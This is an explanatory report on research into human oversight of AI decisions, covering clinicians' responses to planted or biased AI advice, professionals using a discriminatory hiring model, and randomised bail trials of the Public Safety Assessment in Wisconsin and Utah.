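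### Independent judgement with a tiebreaker

Berger and colleagues compare AI advice with what they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. This amounts to a majority vote of two people and the AI.

At the warehouse company, one recruiter would sort all 1,000 applications into interviews and rejections without the tool's ranking. A colleague would then read only the files on which the recruiter and the tool disagreed, about 330 at the average rate of disagreement in the 10 datasets.

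The tiebreakers sided with a right AI in 71% of disagreements and against a wrong one in 47%. Putting these rates in place of 34% and 80% gives

$$56 + 0.71 \times 21 + 0.47 \times 13 \approx 77\%$$

or about 3.5 points more than with advice. The direct estimate from the case-level data is somewhat higher, at 4.45 points (3.73 to 5.27). The tree did better than advice in all 10 datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 points.

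A tiebreaker helps because a second person has no earlier answer to defend. Someone who has just called a mole harmless rarely changes that judgement when the AI calls it cancer, but a colleague who has not yet judged it often reaches the same diagnosis as the AI.

The tree outvotes the AI only when both people disagree with it. If all three judge independently, the AI is right with probability $p$ and each person with probability $q$, the tree corrects the AI in a share $(1-p)q^2$ of cases and overrules it wrongly in a share $p(1-q)^2$. It therefore beats the AI alone only if

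$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2 > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the AI is 95% accurate, each person needs to be right more than 81% of the time. A lone reviewer who ignored the AI would need to be right more than 95% of the time.

In practice people need to be more accurate than this, because their errors overlap with the AI's. If the errors were independent, accuracies of 69% and 77% would give the tree an accuracy of 81%, but in the reconstruction it was 77%.

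The condition is far from being met when people have little skill. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people were 51% accurate. The formula puts the tree's accuracy at about 69%, so the company running the website would get much more accurate results by using the AI alone.

The tree did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third of participants, and 5.6 to 17 points better when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors make the first judgement and save its best diagnosticians for the disagreements.

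The extra accuracy requires a second person to step in for between a fifth and a half of cases, depending on the dataset. The first person gets no help from the AI and so saves no time. The tree also lets more of the AI's errors through. When the AI was wrong, final decisions were correct 11.89 percentage points less often with the tree than with advice.

This can outweigh the gain if letting an AI error stand is much worse than overruling a correct output. Advice becomes the better choice when a missed error is about two to three times as bad, depending on which of the published averages one uses. The warehouse company discussed earlier put the cost of losing a capable supervisor at ten times that of a wasted interview. At that ratio, showing the recruiter the tool's proposed rejections would be better, even though the tree would make fewer mistakes overall.

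Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results by pairing judgments that people had made separately in earlier experiments, so nobody worked under the arrangement itself. Recruiters who know that a colleague will settle disagreements might put less effort into their own decisions, and a tiebreaker who handles only disputed files would soon realise that these are the difficult ones.

### Clinicians with language models

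Medicine has the most experiments with qualified professionals. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies in which 498 physicians made 7,274 case evaluations. Physicians with a language model diagnosed more accurately than those without one, with a *g* of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). The gain is reliable but less than half the average across all kinds of work with generative AI.

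Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, set narrower criteria and found ten studies, few of which measured the same thing. In the two that reported accuracy, clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so this result is almost uninformative. Two other results were more precise. Combined scores for diagnosis and treatment rose by 4.88 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12), and there was no overall time saving.

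Even the 4.88 points may not carry over to another hospital. Wang and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. They also report that clinical documents written with a model were of higher quality but had factual error rates of about 26% to 36%. A physician who signs such a note because it reads well may approve a wrong dose or date.

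In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not consistently do better than it did. An earlier trial found that physicians using GPT-4 did significantly worse than GPT-4 alone. That result prompted *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through cases with the physician. Some physicians saw the model's opinion first, and others gave their own first.

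The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that 70 physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. A better way of working together may have closed most of the gap between the physicians and the AI, but neither group outscored the AI alone.

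### From laboratory tasks to accountable professionals

All 370 effect sizes in the 2024 review come from artificial laboratory or online settings. Berger, Burton and colleagues coded the experiments and found that the median one had 30 cases, and that only 141 effect sizes clearly come from experiments that paid participants for good performance. A participant who misjudges a beer review loses a few cents at most, while a recruiter who rejects the wrong person may face a lawsuit and a doctor's mistake may kill a patient.

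A doctor who could lose her licence may check the AI's advice more carefully than an online volunteer would. She may also follow it against her own judgement, because a mistake is easier to defend if the AI recommended it than if she overruled the AI. Experiments without real consequences can't show which tendency is stronger.

Evidence from professionals is limited. In *Beyond AI advice*, dermatologists and endoscopists made 30% of the judgments but made up only 150 of the 1,229 participants. The 2024 review found no significant difference between types of participants. In the 2026 update, crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments, gained less from AI than other participants. If that holds generally, experiments with crowdworkers understate how much AI helps professionals, but they may not understate how well professionals catch its errors.

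The tasks also differ from real work. In the datasets on reviews and medical images, people mostly judged the same material as the AI. At work, the recruiter can phone a former employer and learn something the tool never had. This is one of the best reasons for involving her, and an experiment that gives her only the file leaves it out.

Other features of laboratory experiments probably make people look better than they would at work. Bansal and colleagues selected reviews on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which leaves more room for synergy than a tool that is far better or far worse. Errors are also common in these experiments. An AI that is wrong 23% of the time makes about seven mistakes in a session of 30 cases. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer may go through 50 files before finding an error, and may have stopped looking by then. Trials that give physicians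 planted errors test professional judgement more directly, but their errors are also more frequent than a good tool's would be.

These experiments provide little evidence about long-term effects, since 332 of the 370 effect sizes come from single-session experiments. After two years of approving the tool's rankings, a recruiter may have become good at spotting its mistakes, or may no longer be able to rank applicants without it.

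## Trials that give professionals wrong or biased advice

The warehouse company can't easily find out how many wrong rejections its recruiter catches, because it doesn't know which rejections are wrong. Researchers avoid this problem by taking cases with known answers, making the AI's advice wrong in some of them, and counting how often the reviewer still gets those cases right. This approximates $h$, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides. Lawmakers who require human approval rely on $h$ being reasonably high.

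*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They missed factual mistakes about as often as omissions. If 95% of drafts were sound, a physician who corrected 30% of the faulty ones would do more harm than good if they also spoiled more than 1.6% of the sound ones.

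### Physicians trained to use AI

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual references.

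Twenty-two of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in scored the answers. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% confidence interval) |
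|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The trial found a large effect despite its small size. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) lists a planned sample of 25 physicians per group, which the researchers expected to be enough to detect a difference of 8 points.

The averages also understate the drop in scores on the three cases with flawed advice, because they include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the physicians given flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the error-free group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did was probably larger.

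Bad advice still influenced physicians who had taken the course. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between flawed advice and correct advice. Part of that gap may be help that the flawed-advice group did not get. If physicians without AI would have scored 75% on the flawed cases, then 10 points of the 23-point gap on those cases would be missing help and 13 would be harm. If they would have scored only 60%, the flawed advice did no harm on average.

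Other trials don't settle which of these is closer to the truth. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians similar cases and used similar scoring. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If correct advice helps that little, nearly all of the gap in Pakistan is harm from wrong advice. But in the later trial of GPT-4 as a diagnostic partner, physicians gained 7 to 10 points.

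### Comparing wrong advice with no advice

*Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* describes a larger trial that did include cases without AI. In it, 457 clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. On two cases without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

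Healthcare Dive reports that the standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. The difference in accuracy between good and bad advice was 14.2 points, about the same as in Pakistan, but here four-fifths of it came from the biased model lowering accuracy.

These figures also give a rough break-even point. If a share $x$ of the AI's predictions is biased, clinicians gain on average only when

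$$2.9\,(1-x) > 11.3\,x$$

which means that $x$ must be below about 20%. That assumes clinicians would respond to each kind of prediction in the same way if biased ones were rarer.

About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that diagnosed pneumonia from signs of old age, such as low bone density. The image highlighted bones instead of lungs, but some clinicians still accepted the diagnosis. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points of accuracy lost with biased models, and that gain could be due to chance.

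Experience helps more, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. A hospital would catch many more errors by having its most experienced radiologists check the AI, but the very experienced radiologists in the study still misrated over half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

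### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

A wrong diagnosis often conflicts with something in the patient's file. Discrimination is harder to spot because each decision can look reasonable by itself. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. For the hiring scenario, the participants did as many sums as they could in five minutes. For the lending scenario, they received a loan of 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

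The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans.

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants in each of 12 rounds. About a third, selected at random, decided alone, another third saw grades from the fair AI, and the rest saw grades from the generic AI. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on the performance of one of the applicants they had chosen.

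Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, so although they deferred little to the AI, they were not rejecting its discriminatory advice in particular.

The AI's influence was weak but still changed whom participants picked. According to the conference paper, participants favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and were biased against women with the generic AI. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), describes the change more cautiously, as less discrimination against men overall and a reversal among male participants. Both report that the generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians.

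Participants' own preferences also affected their choices. Before the experiment, 60% said they preferred German applicants and 51% preferred men, and people tended to favour their own nationality. Those who had stated a stronger preference for a group chose its members more often, and this link was about as strong with either AI as without one. German participants remained biased against Italians even with the fair AI. A bias audit of that tool would have missed this, because the tool itself ignored nationality.

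Participants also earned less by not always following the AI's advice. Bankers with the generic AI got back about 110 tokens per loan, but would have got 120 by following it every time. Always following the fair AI would have earned them 115. An employer that rewards its staff only for results therefore gives them a reason to follow the discriminatory tool. The 120 and 115 figures may be somewhat too high, since the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test the models. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

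A University of Washington experiment found that people followed biased advice much more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants saw simulated AI suggestions with no, moderate or severe racial bias, then picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, which may partly explain the result, because someone who sees no other difference between two candidates has little basis for rejecting the AI's suggestion.

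### A traffic light for doubtful advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could help reviewers tell good advice from bad. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors.

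One group of physicians saw only the advice, while the other also got a two-part nudge. The first part was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give the physicians realistic expectations. The second was a rating for each case, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers calculated by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

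That is a promising result, but it averages over sound and flawed advice, and the split matters a great deal. Here are two ways to get the same 7.6 points:

| | Flawed advice | Sound advice | Average when half the advice is flawed | Average when 5% is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians become more discerning | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| Physicians become more suspicious of everything | +25.2 | −10 | +7.6 | −8.2 |

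In a hospital where the AI is usually right, the first kind of nudge would help slightly and the second would do serious damage. The traffic light varies from case to case, which makes the first kind more likely, but the average alone is not enough to confirm this.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other language models to recognise. A researcher wrote them into otherwise sound advice, so nothing in particular would lead a second model to make the same mistake. When ChatGPT makes an error of its own, perhaps because a disease is poorly covered in medical writing, models trained on much the same text may make the same error. The light would then be green, and the physician might check less carefully than she would without it. A trial could test this with ChatGPT's natural errors, but it would need many more cases because those errors are rarer.

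### Other remedies

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice reduces over-reliance. It can also reduce useful reliance. In the trial of GPT-4 as a diagnostic partner, which had no planted errors, physicians who gave their own opinion first scored lower than those who saw the AI's first. The difference is small, but it suggests that deciding first isn't necessarily best when most of the advice is good.

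Recording a first answer also lets researchers use the strict definition of over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) does this for pathologists who estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. It counts only the cases in which a pathologist's first estimate was on the correct side of 25% and the final estimate, made after a wrong AI prediction, was on the wrong side.

The form of an explanation seems to matter too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on an experiment in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. This may be because radiologists can check each step of the reasoning against the scan. *Trusting the Tool* cites similar evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the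 AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task, but can increase it otherwise.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. On many approval screens, a recruiter can confirm a rejection with one click but has to write a justification to change it. Dropping the justification would be easy, but the company would lose its record of why the recruiter disagreed.

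The measured effects are hard to compare because the trials used different tasks and comparison groups:

| Remedy | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | 72 physicians | 7.6 points higher, averaged over flawed and sound advice |
| Image explanations | 457 clinicians | 2.3 of 11.3 lost points recovered, not statistically significant |
| Own opinion before the AI's | 70 physicians | 82%, compared with 85% for the reverse order; no planted errors |
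| Warning that the AI may discriminate | 951 professionals with AI | Discriminatory AI followed as often as the fair one |
| 20 hours of training | 44 physicians | No untrained group; flawed advice still cost 14 points |

Of the five measures, the traffic light has the best evidence behind it. It is also the only one that rates each particular piece of advice for the reviewer. An image explanation shows what influenced a prediction, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the prediction is right. Reviewers who get training or general warnings learn that some advice will be wrong, but not which advice.

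### When errors are rarer

Half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammography study. A tool that made errors this often would not stay in use for long. With a more accurate tool, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors, even if they never got tired or bored.

To see why, return to the reviewer whose doubt about each output is normally distributed. Let her be fairly skilled, so that wrong outputs raise her doubt by $d = 2$ standard deviations on average. If a share $e$ of outputs is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she makes the fewest mistakes by overriding when her doubt exceeds the average for right outputs by

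$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

standard deviations. As errors become rarer, $t$ rises, because more and more of her doubts are false alarms.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors she catches | Right outputs she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 30% | 72% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

Her skill is the same in every row. A company that tested her with errors in half the files would conclude that she catches 84% of them, and then find that she misses most errors at work. She wouldn't be doing anything wrong unless missed errors are more serious than false alarms. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should catch 75% of the errors at the 5% error rate, even though she would also reject 9% of the correct outputs.

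Psychologists call the human version of this the prevalence effect, and have found it in people who search X-rays and luggage. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, re-analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. Taking a majority vote among seven students made the results slightly worse, because a vote amplifies whichever answer most people tend to give. The students had no AI advice, so this is indirect evidence about AI errors, but it gives reason to doubt that adding more approvers would solve the problem.

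Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform that mixes in images with known answers and gives people feedback on them. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the ordinary images. People missed fewer of the cancerous cells in those images when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did.

The warehouse company could copy this by adding known mistakes to the recruiter's queue, telling her afterwards which ones she missed, and making sure none reached an applicant. It would also learn her real detection rate. But measuring $h$ to within about 10 percentage points requires roughly 100 planted errors. If the company limited them to 2% of her files so that she didn't come to expect them, she would have to review 5,000 files.

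### Written cases and real patients

Researchers can't plant wrong diagnoses in the care of real patients, so the medical trials use written cases. These leave out much of what protects patients in practice, where a doctor on a ward can examine someone again, order another test, or notice after two days that the treatment isn't working. On the other hand, the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and no interruptions, which is better than many doctors get in practice.

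Careless participants in these trials also don't hurt anyone. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Most of the nine used online crowdworkers or tasks unlike the participants' own work. Where experts did realistic tasks, the bias was much weaker or absent, which suggests that some participants in the other studies had no reason to check the advice. Lack of motivation can't be the whole explanation, since the radiologists were experts doing something close to their daily job and were badly misled. The hiring and lending professionals had money at stake, though only a few euros, and still chose no better with AI than without it.

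*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which some physicians saw patients who had first talked to a chatbot. A classifier trained to tell these physicians' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot did little better than chance. The researchers consider this strong evidence that physicians weren't copying the AI's assessments. But nobody planted errors in the trial, so it can't show whether the physicians would have caught them. The notes would also look alike if the physicians had mostly ignored the chatbot, much as the judges in Dane County changed few of their bail decisions after seeing a risk score.

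## Randomised trials with judges in working courts

Researchers can randomly choose the bail cases in which a judge sees a risk score and then follow what happens to the people involved, though they cannot ethically plant false scores in real hearings. A team that includes Kosuke Imai and James Greiner of Harvard has run such trials in Wisconsin and Utah. Both trials tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges who decide on bail shortly after an arrest.

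### Nine inputs, three scores and a local rule

The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures developed the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The tool uses a person's age and eight facts about their charges and record. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the initiative that supports courts using the tool, lists which facts count towards which prediction:

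| Input | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at the current arrest | | Yes | |
| Current violent offence (with an extra entry for people aged 20 or younger) | | | Yes |
| Another charge pending at the time of the arrest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes* | Yes | Yes* |
| Earlier felony conviction | Yes* | Yes | Yes* |
| Earlier violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
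| Missed court date in the past two years | Yes | Yes | |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | Yes | | |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | | Yes | |

(* These two predictions count any earlier conviction, whether for a misdemeanour or a felony.)

Each fact adds points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The points for missed court dates and for new arrests each become a score from 1 to 6. The points for violence determine only whether a flag is present or absent.

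According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021), a missed hearing counts only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. A new arrest counts as new criminal activity, so the objection that arrest records partly reflect police behaviour applies here too.

As Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research points out, the scores are not recommendations. Each jurisdiction writes its own rule for turning them into a recommendation, usually a grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of release. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the researchers classified each recommendation as either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. The judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

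### What people would have done on release

A judge's mistakes are hard to count because no one can observe what people given cash bail would have done if released on a signature alone. This is called the selective labels problem.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a lending company that wanted to test a machine learning model. The company could look up repayment when loan officers had approved an applicant the model would have refused, but not when they had refused an applicant the model would have approved, because no loan had been made.

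The missing records also hide losses to the people being judged. A bad loan shows up in the lender's accounts, but when a reliable borrower is wrongly refused, the loss falls only on the borrower. In court, a judge may hear about a crime committed by someone they released, but there is no comparable record of bail that was set needlessly.

If a judge set cash bail for a reason the record doesn't contain, such as a threat described in the police report, we can't assume that the defendant would have behaved like released people with the same record.

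### How the Dane County trial compared errors

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described their client's job and family, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the offence.

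Randomising doesn't reveal what any particular person would have done, but it makes the two groups alike on average. That is enough to compare error rates. The early counts from the trial, with a new arrest as the outcome, show how:

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) | −1.07 |
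| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) | +0.67 |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) | +0.39 |

The first row holds the false negatives (FN), people whom the judge released and who had a new arrest. The second holds the true negatives (TN), people whom the judge released and who had no new arrest. The third row includes the false positives (FP), people given cash bail who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond, but nobody can count them.

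But together, TN and FP include everyone who would have had no new arrest if released. Apart from chance, this share is the same in both groups, because the case number has nothing to do with how anyone behaves. If TN rises by 0.67 points, FP must therefore fall by 0.67 points, so the change in the error rate is

$$\Delta\text{FN} + \Delta\text{FP} = \Delta\text{FN} - \Delta\text{TN} = -1.07 - 0.67 = -1.74 \text{ points}$$

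This works only if the score affects people's behaviour solely through the judge's decision. If the judge told people their scores and some became more careful, the comparison would mix the effect of knowing the score with the effect of the judge's decision. It also requires that one case does not influence the judge's decision in the next.

### What the judge did with the score

The 2025 version of the analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in the journal *PNAS*, covers the same 1,891 first-arrest cases with slightly updated data. Agreement with the recommendation, about 70% without the score, rose by 5.6 points with it (standard error 2.0). The judge followed recommendations of both kinds more often after seeing them:

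| Recommendation | Cash bail set without seeing the score | Cash bail set after seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |

The judge granted exactly 705 signature bonds in each group, so the score affected who got them but hardly changed how many people did.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests, and they describe these estimates as relatively precise. But a simple calculation from the early counts for new arrests gives a margin of error of about 7 points around the 1.74-point fall. If the score only ever moved the judge towards its recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of decisions. Errors could then have changed by anything from a 5.6-point fall, if every change was right, to a 5.6-point rise, if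 every change was wrong. The margin of error covers nearly all of that range, though adjusting for people's records, as the researchers did, may narrow the margin somewhat. The trial is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't show whether the few decisions that changed got better or worse.

The result is also interim. It covers around 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues presented it in 2024 to illustrate their method.

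The first analysis had found hints that the score affected women and men differently. The share of women given cash bail was 20.9% without the score and 16.2% with it, while the share of men was 26.4% without it and 28.2% with it. Gaps of that size could easily be due to chance with only 400 women in the data. Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences.

### The score without the judge

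Judges decided every case in Dane County, but the researchers know what the score would have recommended in each one. They could therefore calculate bounds on how many errors there would have been if the score alone had decided.

In the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the score, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge granted a signature bond where the recommendation was cash bail, and the court knows how those people behaved. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail where the recommendation was a signature bond, and the outcome on release is unknown.

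For violent crime, the unknown outcomes hardly matter. In the early counts, only 36 of all the people the judge released without seeing the score had a new violent arrest. Even if we favour the score by assuming that all 36 were among the 195 and that none of the 89 would have committed a violent crime, the score would have been right in 125 of the 284 disagreements and the judge in 159.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge for both missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often. This pattern was particularly strong for non-white arrestees, even though the score doesn't use race as an input.

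This doesn't make the judge a good predictor of violence. Only about 5% of people had a new violent arrest, so giving everyone a signature bond would have produced far fewer errors still.

The ranking also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, the evidence clearly favours the judge if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one missed violent offender. If the missed offender is more than about three times as bad, the evidence is inconclusive. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favours the judge only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing, so this result is less secure than the one for violence. The evidence did not clearly favour the score at any ratio of badness between 0.01 and 100.

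They also looked for cases where the judge would do better with the score. The best rule they found showed it only when the violence flag was present and both other scores were relatively high, but this would have lowered the error rate for new arrests by just one percentage point.

### Utah judges working from paper files

The Utah trial is about five times as large. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first-arrest cases from four counties. Judges there make the first bail decision online, without a hearing. They read the charges and the officer's sworn account, and can search criminal records. In a random half of cases, they also see the PSA. The trial left out an unknown number of people with records in other states, because the software couldn't read those records.

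The table gives shares of all cases in each group, with the last row found by subtraction:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release not recommended, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

With the score, judges released 23.6% of people, up from 18.3% without it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Agreement with the recommendation rose by 6 percentage points, about as much as in Wisconsin, but judges still departed from it in more than half of cases.

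The tool recommended against release in nearly the same share of cases in both places, 36% in Dane County and 35% in Utah. Without the score, the Wisconsin judge set cash bail in 25% of cases and the Utah judges in 82%. The recommendations were therefore harsher than the Wisconsin judge's own decisions and much more lenient than the Utah judges', so the same tool could make decisions stricter or more lenient depending on the court.

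The extra releases in Utah didn't lead to a clear rise in crime. Combining the published arrest rates shows that 16.3% of people in the group without the score had a new arrest within two years, compared with 17.1% in the group with it. The margin of error on that difference is about 1.5 points, so the true effect could be zero or a rise of a little over two points.

### What a triage score adds

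When judges did not see the score, 9.8% of the people they released in line with the tool's recommendation had a new arrest, compared with 14.0% of those they gave cash bail although the tool recommended release. The judges may have recognised riskier people from the police account, or cash bail may have made new arrests more likely, for example because people lost their jobs while in jail. A risk score can't separate these explanations, because it only predicts what people do if released.

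Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would also predict what people do if the judge sets bail. With two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, there are four kinds of people:

| | No new arrest with cash bail | New arrest with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest if released | Safe | Backlash |
| New arrest if released | Preventable | Hopeless |

Suppose Ann and Ben have the same risk score, each with a 30% chance of a new arrest if released. Cash bail would lower Ann's chance to 5% but leave Ben's at 30%. If setting bail is a fifth as bad as a crime, it is worthwhile for Ann, because it prevents 0.25 crimes on average and does as much harm as 0.20 crimes. It is not worthwhile for Ben, because it does the same harm without preventing any crime.

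The framework can also include regret, a penalty for setting bail when release would have turned out fine, or for releasing someone when bail would have prevented an arrest. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the calculation assumes that the values attached to the two outcomes can be added together, and that the judge's decision gives no information about a person's behaviour beyond what the researchers have on record. The second assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because there was no hearing and the researchers obtained the files the judges saw.

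Under this framework, whether judges do better with or without the score depends on the values chosen. The more weight is placed on avoiding cash bail, the wider the range of other values for which judges do better with the score, mainly because they release more people after seeing it. Adding some regret also tends to favour the score at first, but this effect weakens as regret grows, because more releases also mean more arrests that bail might have prevented. Following the score alone would release about 65% of people, so a high weight on avoiding cash bail should favour that option even more.

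Imai and colleagues compared the judges with the best rule that uses at most two questions about each case. The rule's results worsened much less than the judges' as the weight given to bail and regret increased. But the researchers haven't built a triage score that a court could use. Before building one, a court would have to decide how many unnecessary bails are as bad as one crime. Judges now make that decision case by case, without writing down a number.

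### Judges whose overrides help

An average across judges can hide large differences between them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 bail judges in a court that assigns cases at random. A lenient judge releases people whom a stricter colleague would have detained, so comparing judges helps researchers estimate how some detained defendants would have behaved if released.

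Some of the judges did better than the algorithm they were overriding. They were less likely to release people when the file described aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict how a defendant will behave. When the researchers added such details to a model of the judges' choices, its predictions became more accurate for the better judges and less accurate for the worse ones. This suggests the better judges used the extra information more consistently. With 62 judges, the evidence for what separates the two groups is only suggestive.

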